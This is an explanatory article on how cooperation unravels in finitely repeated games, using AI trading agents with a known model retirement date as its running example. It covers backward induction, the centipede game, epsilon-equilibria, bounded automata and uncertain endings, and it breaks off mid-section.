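# Known retirement dates and the unraveling of cooperation among AI agents

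## Repeated games and how a known last round undoes cooperation

In game theory, *unraveling* is the loss of cooperation between parties who know in advance when their dealings will end. Suppose two manufacturers use AI agents to swap surplus parts every Monday. Each crate leaves before the other arrives, so each agent must decide whether to send the good parts it promised or keep them and send rejects, without knowing what the other has chosen. As long as another Monday is coming, an agent that sends rejects risks getting rejects back. Now suppose both agents know that the tenth Monday from now will be the last, because the system behind one of them will be retired that week. On the tenth Monday, neither has anything to lose by sending rejects. Each can work this out beforehand, so it knows that sending good parts on the ninth Monday won't get it good parts on the tenth, and it has no reason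 to send them on the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier Monday, back to the first.

A *model* is a trained AI system, such as the ones behind chatbots. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, handling a single conversation or one agent's run at a task. Many instances of the same model can run at once. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and decides how long to keep it available, and the *deployer* is whoever puts it to work, in the example the manufacturer. *Deprecation* is the announcement that a model will go out of service, usually with a date. *Retirement* is the day the model stops answering requests (OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls it the shutdown). Both purchasing agents could learn from a deprecation notice which Monday is the last.

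### The game and its equilibria

The weekly swap has the structure of the *prisoner's dilemma*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the usual account credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners and their sentences. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and they choose at the same time. Call the following the standard payoffs, with A's payoff first in each cell:

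| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for A whatever B does, which means it *strictly dominates* cooperating. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. In a single round, only the order of the four payoffs matters. When players add up payoffs over many rounds, the sizes matter too, and theorists usually require steady cooperation to yield at least as much as taking turns exploiting each other. In this game, steady cooperation gives each player 3 a round, while taking turns gives an average of 2.5.

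In a *repeated game*, the same players play a one-round game, called the *stage game*, again and again, and see after each round what the other did. A player's payoff is the sum over all rounds. A *strategy* is a complete plan, with a move for every situation the player might face. Rasmusen (2005) points out in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* that even the five-round prisoner's dilemma gives each player more than two billion strategies. With ten rounds, a plan that reacts only to the other player's moves needs one entry for the first round, two for the second (because the other player may have made either of two moves in the first), four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth. That comes to 1,023 entries with two options each, so the number of such plans is 2 to the power 1,023, which has 308 digits and is far too large for anyone to solve the game by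 listing them.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In games with several moves, though, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that the player would have no reason to carry out. In Rasmusen's example, a chain store has outlets in twenty markets, each of which a competitor might enter. The store threatens to fight every entrant at a loss to itself. If every competitor believes this and stays out, everyone is making a best reply, and the store never has to take the loss. But if a competitor did enter the twentieth market, the store would have no reason to fight, because fighting would lose money and no further competitor would remain to deter. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a concept due to the economist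 Reinhard Selten, excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce.

An endless game can support cooperation. Under *grim trigger*, both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Because no round is the last, a player that defects at any point gains 2 once but loses 2 in every later round.

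### The proof for ten rounds

When the last round is known, *backward induction* determines the outcome. This means solving the last move first, then the one before it, and so on to the beginning.

The reasoning starts with round ten, when A has a total *s* from the first nine rounds that no move can now change. If B cooperates, A finishes with *s* + 5 by defecting and *s* + 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A finishes with *s* + 1 by defecting and *s* + 0 by cooperating. A therefore defects, and by the same comparison so does B. Both get 1 in round ten, whatever happened in the earlier rounds.

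Now round nine. Each player can see that round ten will bring it exactly 1, whatever the two of them do this week. The choice in round nine is therefore the stage game with 1 added to every entry:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **A defects** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Adding the same number to every entry does not change which of two entries is larger. Defecting still earns a player 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector, so both players defect in round nine, again regardless of the history.

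The same argument works for any round *k*. Suppose both players will defect in every round after *k*, no matter what has happened by then. Those later rounds are worth 10 − *k* to each player, so the choice in round *k* is the stage game with 10 − *k* added to every entry. Defecting is still better by 2 or by 1, so both players defect in round *k* as well. Since both defect in round ten, they also defect in round nine, then in round eight, and so on back to round one.

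Two players who reason this way finish ten rounds with 10 points each, where steady cooperation would have given them 30. A longer game does not restore cooperation, and it increases the number of points they lose. Over a thousand rounds, they would finish with 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Valuing later payoffs less than earlier ones does not help either, because it gives more weight to the immediate gain from defecting, as Rasmusen notes about discounting in general.

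The step works because the added number is the same in all four cells, since nothing the players do now changes what they will do later. Suppose B wanted to give A a reason to cooperate on the ninth Monday. A gives up 2 by cooperating with a cooperator (3 instead of 5), so B would have to make A's tenth-Monday payoff at least 2 higher after good parts than after rejects. B can announce that it will send rejects next week if A cheats now and good parts if A is fair. But A can tell that the promise of good parts is false, because B will send rejects on the last Monday either way. B therefore has no way to reward A for cooperating on the ninth.

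### What the proof rests on

The proof uses three facts about the game.

The first is that the number of rounds is finite. The induction needs a last round to start from. The players don't have to be certain of getting that far, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Kavka (1983) the observation that an upper bound on the number of rounds is enough if both players know it, since anyone who reached the bound would know that no further round could follow. (An ending drawn at random with no upper bound is a different case.)

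The second assumption is that the number of rounds is *common knowledge*, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The proof needs one more layer of this knowledge for each earlier round. In round ten, A only has to know that the round is the last. In round nine, A also has to know that B knows this, because otherwise B's move in round ten might still depend on what A does now. In round eight, A has to know that B will defect in round nine whatever A does, and B will do so because B knows that A knows which round is last. If A has read a deprecation notice but does not know whether B has read it, A knows when the game ends, but the argument fails at round nine.

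Third, the stage game has only one equilibrium, which is why the proof could assume the same play in round ten "whatever happened before". *Notes for Repeated Games* (Modica, 2025), following a textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, gives the general theorem that if the stage game has a single Nash equilibrium, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the finitely repeated game consists of playing it in every round. If the stage game had two equilibria, players could let the last round depend on the earlier ones, and the added number would no longer have to be the same in every cell.

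The proof also assumes that the players care only about their own totals, reason without mistakes, and go on expecting the same of each other. Most of the dispute about the proof concerns these assumptions. The argument goes back at least to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). Sugden (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning in Repeated Games*, credits them with it and reports that theorists had widely accepted its formal validity ever since. After carrying the argument through a hundred rounds, Luce and Raiffa added that they would not play that way themselves.

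The result also holds when players change partners every round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states it for a population of agents built on large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots. In the paper's *donation game*, one agent, the donor, can give up some of its own payoff to give its partner a larger benefit. Donor and recipient then change roles and move on to new partners, and no pair meets twice. An agent can't return a favor to the one who did it, so only reputation could give a donor a selfish reason to be generous. Yet with a known number of rounds, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium has every donor refusing in every round, even if every agent can see everything that every other agent has ever done. A donor in the last round has no later round in which a good record could help it, so it refuses however generous its partner has been.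 A donor in the round before therefore gains nothing from a good record and also refuses, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The theorem assumes that agents maximize their own payoff, and experiments are needed to show how language models actually play.

### Every Nash equilibrium, not only the subgame-perfect ones

In every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every round they actually play. This holds even for equilibria that contain empty threats, which subgame perfection excludes by definition, so allowing such threats would not produce cooperation.

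The proof of this does not start from the last round of the game. It starts from the last round with any cooperation in it. Suppose there were a Nash equilibrium in which somebody cooperates somewhere along the way, and suppose the last time this happens is in round seven, where A cooperates. Both players then defect in rounds eight, nine and ten, and A collects 3 points from those. Let A defect in round seven instead, and keep defecting to the end. In round seven A gains 2 if B was cooperating, or 1 if B was defecting. B may now respond in the last three rounds with whatever its strategy has in store, but a player that defects never gets less than 1 in a round, so A still collects at least 3. A gains something now and loses nothing later. The strategy it started with was not a best reply after all, which contradicts the assumption. Round seven was arbitrary, so no round can be the last cooperative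 one, and a finite game without a last cooperative round has no cooperative rounds. (Players that choose at random don't escape: apply the argument to the last round in which anyone cooperates with some positive probability.)

The unraveling depends on the fact that B cannot make A worse off than mutual defection already does. A player's *minmax* payoff is the lowest payoff that opponents can force on that player when the player replies as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, the same as the equilibrium payoff.

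Modica gives an example in which players cooperate despite a known last round. Take a game much like the prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, a lone defector gets 4 and its victim 0, and mutual defection pays 1 each. Then add a third move, "punish", which leaves the opponent with −1 at best and pays the punisher 0 at most. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of the stage game, because defecting is always better than punishing. Now suppose the game is played twice, and both players plan to cooperate in the first round, then defect in the second if the other player cooperated and punish if it didn't. A player that sticks to the plan gets 3 + 1 = 4. A player that defects in the first round gets 4 and then at most −1, for a total of at most 3. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium with cooperation in the first round, even though the stage game has only one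 equilibrium. It isn't subgame-perfect, because carrying out the punishment would hurt the punisher. The prisoner's dilemma has no such move, so even empty threats can't sustain cooperation there.

Rasmusen points out that if both players commit at the same moment to a full strategy for all ten rounds, they still defect throughout, because their strategies only have to form a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium has that outcome. The result changes if A commits first and B can see the commitment. If A commits to grim trigger, B's best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. With the standard payoffs, A then gets 27 and B gets 32, whereas each would get 10 if both defected throughout.

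The result covers only what the players actually do. Their strategies can still differ in what they prescribe for situations that never arise. Suppose A always defects, and B does too, except that B would cooperate in round ten if A had cooperated in all of the first nine rounds. A would have to give up 9 points to gain 4 from B's cooperation, so it defects throughout, and the two strategies are best replies to each other. Both players defect in all ten rounds, just as they would if B's strategy were to defect unconditionally.

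Defecting is dominant in the stage game, meaning it is best whatever the other player does, but always defecting is not dominant in the repeated game and does badly against some strategies. Suppose B plays grim trigger for ten rounds. A player that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while one that always cooperates gets 30. A player that cooperates before round *k* and defects from then on gets 12 + 2*k*, so each round it delays defecting adds 2 points. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for a total of 32.

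B can do the same calculation. If B expects A to defect in round ten, B does best to cooperate for eight rounds and defect from round nine, which scores 30 instead of the 28 B would get by waiting until round ten. If A expects that, A should start defecting in round eight. Each time a player anticipates the other's reasoning one step further, the first defection moves one round earlier, until both players defect from the start.

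## What the unraveling argument assumes about the players

Defecting in round ten requires only that a player prefer more points to fewer and know that no other round follows. Defecting then earns more points whatever the other player does, so the player doesn't need to consider how the other one thinks.

A player has to assume much more to defect in round one than in round ten. In round nine, A defects because it expects B to defect in round ten whatever happens, which requires A to believe that B prefers more points. In round eight, A has to expect B to defect in round nine whatever happens. B will do so only if B believes that A prefers more points, so A needs a belief about B's belief. Each earlier round adds a layer, and by round one A needs nine of them, in addition to the layers of knowledge about when the game ends. So one can consistently expect two purchasing agents to cheat each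 other on the last Monday but doubt that they will on the first.

### The centipede game

The economist Robert Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, introduced a game in which this chain of beliefs is easy to inspect. Two players take turns, and each sees every earlier move. The player whose turn it is can take, which ends the game, or pass, which lets the other player decide. Theorists now call it the *centipede game*, after a version with a hundred moves. Here is a version with three, using the payoffs in Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*:

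| How the game ends | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A takes at the first move | 2 | 1 |
| B takes at the second move | 1 | 4 |
| A takes at the third move | 4 | 3 |
| A passes at the third move | 3 | 6 |

A would take at the third move because 4 is more than 3. B expects this, so B would take at the second move and get 4 instead of 3. A expects that, so A takes at the first move and gets 2 instead of 1. The game ends immediately with 2 for A and 1 for B, although both would have got more if each had passed once.

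According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, this outcome follows if both players are rational, each knows that the other is, and A also knows that B knows that A is. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny showed that adding one more layer of knowledge creates a problem. If B knows everything that A knows, B can work out that A will take at the first move, so B expects never to get a turn. If A passes anyway, B's beliefs can't all be true. Common knowledge of rationality includes this extra layer and infinitely many more, so B can't keep treating rationality as common knowledge after A passes. But A had to predict how B would reply to a pass in order to decide that taking was better.

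After A passes, B may conclude that A made a mistake, or that A is rational but has doubts about B. Either way, as Pacuit and Roy note in their lecture slides, rationality is not common knowledge, so B has to guess what A will do next. B gets 4 by taking. By passing, it gets 3 if A takes next and 6 if A passes again, so passing is better if B thinks the chance of a second pass is more than one in three. Having just seen A pass, B might well think so. A can anticipate this. If A passes at the first move, it gets 1 if B takes and 4 if B passes, which is better on average than the sure 2 from taking if the chance that B passes is more than one in three. Even an entirely selfish A can therefore have a good reason to pass, which the argument rules out.

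Rosenthal thought players should treat each other's later moves as uncertain, like a roll of dice. He asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum and leaving the decision to an anonymous but "very sensible" stranger, who could either give them a million dollars and earn one dollar, or leave both with nothing. The people he asked were always willing to accept a sure sum of less than a million. The poll was informal, but it suggests that few people would stake a million dollars on even one layer of belief in another person's rationality.

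Small doubts of this kind grow as the induction works backward. For a longer centipede game, Rosenthal supposed that a player makes the better of its two moves with probability 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoff, up to a maximum of 1. The last player gains 1 by taking, so it takes with probability 0.9. The player before it gets 8 by taking and an average of 7.3 by passing (7 if the last player takes and 10 if the last player passes). The difference is 0.7, so this player passes with probability 0.22. One move earlier, the probability of passing is about 0.36, and it reaches 1 before the calculation gets back to the first move. The formula is only an illustration, but the same thing happens whenever players become less predictable as the difference in payoff shrinks. A 10 percent doubt about the last move can then reverse the prediction for the first.

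### Aumann's theorem and the objection to it

Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, argued that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who begin with a common belief in each other's rationality can't assume that this belief will survive no matter how they play. If A surprises B by cooperating in round one, B may conclude that A is playing something like grim trigger, and B's best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate until the last round. The backward induction argument assumes instead that B will expect defection after any history. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) tries to defend the argument's conclusion with a weaker assumption. The players need not believe that they will be rational in later rounds, as long as they don't believe that they will be irrational.

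Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives the definition of rationality behind this result. A player is rational if, at each of its decision points, it does not know of another strategy that would earn it more from there on. This must hold even at decision points the player knows the game will never reach.

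With that definition, the proof is an induction on knowledge. The player at the last decision point knows which move is better for it, so if it is rational, it plans to make that move. Everyone knows that it is rational, so everyone knows what it plans. The player before it then knows what would follow each of its own moves, and it too plans the better one. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to the first. The theorem requires that no player be indifferent between outcomes it might have to choose between. The theorem as stated does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where players move simultaneously, but the same induction works there because defecting in the last round is better whichever move the other player makes.

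Aumann's assumption is also consistent. The tutorial gives a model in which it holds. The model has only one possible state of the world, in which everyone follows the backward-induction plan. Since nobody makes a surprising move, nobody's beliefs are contradicted.

The economist Ken Binmore had raised the problem of surprising moves in 1987, and Aumann's theorem did not change his mind. In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, Binmore grants that the theorem's conclusion follows from its premises but objects to the premises. A rational player takes at the first move because of what would happen if it passed. But if passing would be irrational, he argues, then a pass would be evidence that A is irrational, and B would be foolish to ignore it when choosing its reply. Binmore therefore wants any model of a player to allow for irrational behavior. He also points to a Nash equilibrium of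 the three-move centipede in which A takes for certain and B would pass with probability one third. With the payoffs above, A then gets 2 on average whether it takes or passes, so rationality alone doesn't require it to take.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker built a model in which rationality is common knowledge and play still departs from backward induction. Joseph Halpern explained it with a game that has the same three moves and no conflict of interest between the players. Both get 2 if A stops at the first move, 1 if B stops at the second, 0 if A stops at the third and 3 if nobody stops. Under backward induction nobody stops, but in the model A stops at once because it knows that B would stop at the second move. A pass by A would surprise B and leave it unsure that A would pass again, so B would accept 1 to avoid the risk of 0. Each player's plan makes sense given what that player would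 believe at the time.

Under Aumann's definition, B's plan is irrational, because B knows at the start that A would pass at the third move. As Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, shows, the two results differ in how they read the phrase "if the player were to reach this point". Aumann judges the player's choice there by what it knew when the game began, while Stalnaker judges it by what the player would believe after getting there. Both theorems are correct. (In this game, the doubt that follows a surprise destroys a good outcome, so allowing players to change their minds does not always favor cooperation.)

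Aumann later found a proof for the centipede game that avoids the question. *On the Centipede Game* assumes only that players choose rationally at the points they actually reach, and that this is common knowledge at the start. If the latest move the game could reach under this assumption weren't the first, the player moving just before it would know that the other player would take there, and would do better by taking first. So the latest reachable move must be the first. The reasoning resembles the proof that a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no last cooperative round.

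Even this version depends on knowledge in the strict sense, which can't turn out to be false. Asheim (1999) contrasts Aumann's result with the opposite conclusion of Elchanan Ben-Porath. Ben-Porath's players start out certain of each other's rationality but can give up that certainty after an event they thought had no chance of happening. In his framework, A may pass at the first move. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009), in *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, recover backward induction by assuming that the players' belief in each other's rationality is stable, meaning that it survives whatever moves they see.

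The disagreement is therefore about how players respond to surprises, which a proof can't settle. The unraveling needs players who treat every round as the start of a new game and expect rational play from then on, whatever has happened so far. Defection in round ten of the ten-round game doesn't depend on this policy, but the rest of the unraveling does. B would have to watch A cooperate eight times and still be certain that A will defect in round nine. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls the policy "limited and perhaps implausible", and it is least plausible when players often depart from the predicted play.

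### Players who settle for almost the best

Backward induction also assumes that a player will switch strategies for any gain, however small. Roy Radner dropped this assumption in *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives* (1980), a study of firms that jointly hold back production to keep prices high. An *epsilon-equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by switching. A Nash equilibrium is the case where epsilon is zero.

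If both players use grim trigger for 1,000 rounds of the standard game, each gets 3,000 points. The best reply, defecting only in the last round, would earn 3,002, so a player who cooperates throughout gives up 2 points, or 0.002 a round. If both players disregard differences that small, cooperation in all 1,000 rounds is an epsilon-equilibrium. In a ten-round game, the same 2 points come to 0.2 a round, so the players would have to disregard differences a hundred times as large. On this account, cooperation is easier to sustain in longer games, whereas in the exact theory the length makes no difference.

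The weakness is that the average includes rounds that are already over. A player in round 1,000 can't change the first 999, so defecting would gain it 2 points in the only round it has left. If players always average over the remaining rounds, including the current one, cooperating to the end gives up 0.02 points a round with 100 rounds left and 0.2 with ten left. A player with a tolerance of 0.002 would reject that plan as early as round two, when 999 rounds remain.

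More tolerant players can still cooperate for most of a long game if they plan to stop early. In a 1,000-round game, players with a tolerance of 0.1 points a round can cooperate for 981 rounds and then defect for the last 19. A player who defects early, in round 981, gains 2 points over the 20 rounds it has left, or exactly 0.1 a round. In earlier rounds, the most a player can gain by departing from the plan is still 2 points, but the gain per round is smaller because more rounds are left. The period of defection stays at 19 rounds however long the game is. These players couldn't use such a plan in a ten-round game, because they would never have 20 rounds left.

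### Players too simple to count

Abraham Neyman kept the assumption that players choose exact best replies but limited the strategies they can use. In *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), each player chooses a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, to play for it. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

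In a three-round game against grim trigger, the best plan is to cooperate twice and then defect, for 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 points. A machine with two states can't do this, because its input is the same after rounds one and two: the opponent cooperated. If it stays in its cooperating state after round one, it also stays there after round two, so it cooperates in all three rounds and gets 9. If it switches after round one, it defects in round two and gets at most 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. If it defects from the start, it gets at most 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. No two-state machine does better than 9, so when both players are limited to two states, grim trigger is a best reply to itself, and two players who use it cooperate in all three rounds.

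The same reasoning works for a game of *T* rounds. A machine needs *T* states to cooperate until the last round and then defect, because the other player makes the same cooperative move each time and only the machine's state can distinguish the rounds. If both players can use at least 2 states but at most *T* − 1, cooperating in every round is a Nash equilibrium. With ten Mondays, a limit of nine states is therefore enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

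Neyman also showed that cooperation can survive when the machines are large enough to count the rounds. For any whole number *k*, if the game is long enough and both machines' state limits lie between the *k*-th root of *T* and *T* to the power *k*, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages at least 3 − 1/*k* points a round. With *k* = 10, each player averages at least 2.9, even if the machines have up to *T* to the tenth power states. Roughly, these equilibria make the players remember and act on randomly chosen patterns of moves, which uses up the states they would need for counting. But the limit must still rule out some plans. In a ten-round game, a machine with 1,023 states can carry out every plan that reacts to the other player's moves, and if both players have machines that large, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

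Neyman's automata have no clock, so they must use their own states to count rounds. An AI agent that can read the date on a purchase order doesn't need to count. If an automaton also received the number of the coming round as an input, two states would be enough for it to cooperate until the last Monday and then defect. Limited memory therefore does little to prevent defection in the last round when the agent can read the retirement date, although the agent may still fail to reason back from that date to the first round.

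## When nobody knows which round is the last

Suppose the two purchasing agents have no retirement date to look up. After each Monday, they trade again the next week with probability *p*, no matter how long they have been trading. If this *continuation probability* is high enough, grim trigger supports cooperation from the first Monday on.

### The threshold

Assume that B plays grim trigger and that nobody has defected yet. The next round takes place with probability *p*, the one after it with probability *p*², and so on. If A always cooperates, its expected total from the current round on is

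3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*).

If A defects now, it gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round that takes place, because both players then defect for good:

5 + *p* + *p*² + … = 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*. So *p* has to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

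A can't improve on this by defecting later, because the future looks the same from every round. The threat is also credible, because once somebody has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply is to defect. Two players who use grim trigger are therefore in a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever *p* is at least 1/2.

A shorter calculation gives the same number. If A defects, it gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 points in every later round, so it should cooperate if it expects at least one more round on average after the current one. With a constant *p*, the expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), which equals 1 when *p* is 1/2. This condition also works when the continuation probability changes over time, as long as the expected number of later rounds is at least 1 in every round the players might reach.

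At *p* = 1/2 the game lasts two rounds on average. In the exact theory, two agents can cooperate in this game but not in one they know will last exactly a thousand rounds. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever *p* is, so the threshold only determines when cooperation is possible. A later section uses laboratory comparisons of random and fixed endings to examine whether people cooperate when they can.

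### A latest possible date

As Kavka observed, an uncertain ending doesn't help if both players know a date by which the game must be over. Suppose the last Monday is equally likely to be any of the next hundred. The agents would defect on the first Monday even though they can expect 49.5 more, far above the one they need. On the hundredth Monday, both would defect because no more can follow. On the ninety-ninth, there is an even chance of one more Monday, worth 1 point to each of them. That adds 0.5 to every payoff in the stage game, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier Monday, back to the first.

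*how do we really escape prisoners dilemmas*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, describes a puzzle that follows from this. People are mortal and the Sun won't last, so every real game is finite, yet people cooperate. One reply is that people don't know which round will be the last, even though their lives are finite. The point about upper bounds answers this reply.

That answer is correct about exact equilibria, but it relies heavily on events that will almost certainly never happen. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.9. The players then expect nine more rounds at any point, and grim trigger easily sustains cooperation. If we add a firm stop after round 1,000, the theory predicts defection in round one. Yet the chance of reaching round 1,000 is 0.9 to the power 999, or about 2 in 10 to the power 46. In round one, a plan to cheat in round 1,000 is worth only 2 points multiplied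 by that chance. Players who ignore tiny differences, like those in Radner's model, would have no reason to start the unraveling from there. The bound would also have to be common knowledge, and knowing that everyone will die eventually doesn't give the players a definite number.

### A rising hazard

Cooperation can start to unravel even when the game has no latest possible end date, if the end becomes likely enough. The *hazard* is the chance that the current round is the last, given that the game has reached it, which equals 1 minus the continuation probability. The table compares two schedules on which the hazard at first rises by 10 percentage points a round. It levels off at 90 percent on the steep schedule and at 50 percent on the flat one.

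| Round | Steep: hazard | Steep: expected later rounds | Flat: hazard | Flat: expected later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.66 | 10% | 2.73 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.96 | 20% | 2.03 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.44 | 30% | 1.54 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.06 | 40% | 1.20 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.77 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.55 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 7 | 70% | 0.37 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.22 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 9 and after | 90% | 0.11 | 50% | 1.00 |

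On the flat schedule, the players always expect at least one more round, which is just enough for grim trigger to work throughout.

In round nine or any later round of the steep schedule, a player gives up at least 1 point right away by cooperating. In return, the other player can at most give it 5 points instead of 1 in every later round, a gain of 4 per round. With an expected 0.11 rounds still to come, that gain is worth 0.44 points, so no promise or threat can make cooperation worthwhile. Both players therefore defect from round nine on, whatever happened earlier, and backward induction extends defection to round one. In rounds one to four, each would cooperate if it could rely on the other to keep playing grim trigger, but each can work out that the other won't.

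The two games last 3.66 and 3.73 rounds on average. They are identical unless play reaches round six, which happens 15 percent of the time. One can support cooperation in every round and the other in none, so what matters is how the players expect the game to end if it goes on for unusually long. The average length says very little about it. (For developers' schedules, this makes notice periods and "not sooner than" dates important, and a later section returns to them.)

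Grim trigger fails if the continuation probability stays below 1/2 after some known date. Other arrangements can work at slightly lower probabilities. With a constant continuation probability of at least 1/4, two players can take turns exploiting each other, because the one who gives up 1 point this week has a good enough chance of getting 5 next week. If the probability stays below 1/5, no cooperation of any kind is possible, by the argument from round nine.

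This result depends on the choice being all or nothing. In some games the players choose an amount, as when two firms decide how far to hold back production. They can then sustain a little cooperation even when the game is unlikely to continue, because cheating gains them little when both are holding back only slightly. Salmi (2024) reports in *Private Information about the Game Horizon* that Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) worked out how fast the continuation probability can fall toward zero in such games and still support cooperation.

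### When each player has its own information

The economist Larry Samuelson showed in 1987 that mutual cooperation can occur in equilibrium in a finite game if each player has private information about the number of rounds. He considered this assumption more plausible than complete uncertainty about the length. The induction then fails at its first backward step because B may believe in the last round that more rounds will follow, so B's move in that round can still depend on how A has behaved.

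*Time to Defect* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2007) describes a model in which each of two players receives a number. The larger number is the true number of rounds, and the smaller is lower by a fixed amount, say five. A player who receives 15 knows that the other has either 10 or 20, so the game will last either 15 or 20 rounds, and the player thinks both equally likely.

Suppose A receives the number 15 and B receives 10, so the game lasts 15 rounds. Both cooperate unless the other has defected or they know for certain that the current round is the last. When round eleven begins, B learns that its number was the smaller one and that the game will end after round fifteen, while A learns nothing. If B cooperates in round fourteen and defects in round fifteen, it gets 3 + 5 = 8. If it defects in round fourteen, A will retaliate in round fifteen, and B gets 5 + 1 = 6. B therefore waits until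 round fifteen to defect.

This works only if A is willing to cooperate in round fifteen. If that round is the last, A loses 1 point by cooperating, because it gets 0 instead of 1. If the game goes on to round twenty, A can cooperate in rounds fifteen through nineteen and cheat in round twenty, for 15 + 5 = 20 points, while cheating in round fifteen would bring 5 + 5 = 10. If both endings are equally likely, cooperating is better by 4.5 points on average. The published version, *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), states that cooperation until the second-last round and mutual defection throughout are both subgame-perfect outcomes.

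Both players in this example know the game can't last more than 20 rounds. But A thinks B may have received 20, in which case B would consider 25 rounds possible. B would then think A may have received 25 and consider 30 possible, and so on. So although each player knows an upper bound, no upper bound is common knowledge. If the players knew of a highest number that anyone could receive, the induction would start there and cooperation would unravel again.

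Renault (1997), in *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games*, proves a much more general result. Each player knows an upper bound on the game's length but thinks the other may overestimate the length. If the players care enough about later payoffs and enough rounds remain, they can sustain any achievable pair of average payoffs that is better for both than an equilibrium of the stage game. With the standard payoffs, that means any achievable pair in which both get more than 1 per round.

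Salmi's model is closer to the case of two AI agents that different developers will retire. Each player knows its own exit date but not the other's, and the game ends when the first of them leaves. The dates are independent, and each player's chance of staying for another round is the same in every round. The players cooperate until someone defects, and each defects in its own last round. A player with two rounds left has a reason to cooperate, because its partner probably has a later exit date and will cooperate in the next round if neither defects now.

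In Salmi's game, where cheating saves a player the same amount whatever its partner does, the condition for cooperation is the same as if neither player knew its own date. With the standard payoffs, the condition is slightly easier to meet, because a player gains less by cheating a partner who may already be in its own last round. Each player's chance of staying another round has to be at least 0.64, compared with 0.71 if neither knew its date.

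This simple strategy fails when the exit dates are strongly correlated. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and that the two dates are identical with some probability and independent otherwise. Once that probability reaches 1/2, the strategy is no longer an equilibrium, however long the players expect to stay, because a player with two rounds left thinks its partner is too likely to have two rounds left as well for the strategy to be worth following.

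### Everyone knows the date, but it isn't common knowledge

Now let both agents depend on the same system, so that there is a single date for both to know. Before the first Monday, A reads the deprecation notice and its software forwards the date to B. B's software confirms automatically, A's software confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost, which happens to each message with a probability of 10 percent. (The device comes from Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989, in which the missing layers of knowledge do harm, because they stop two players from coordinating on something good for both.)

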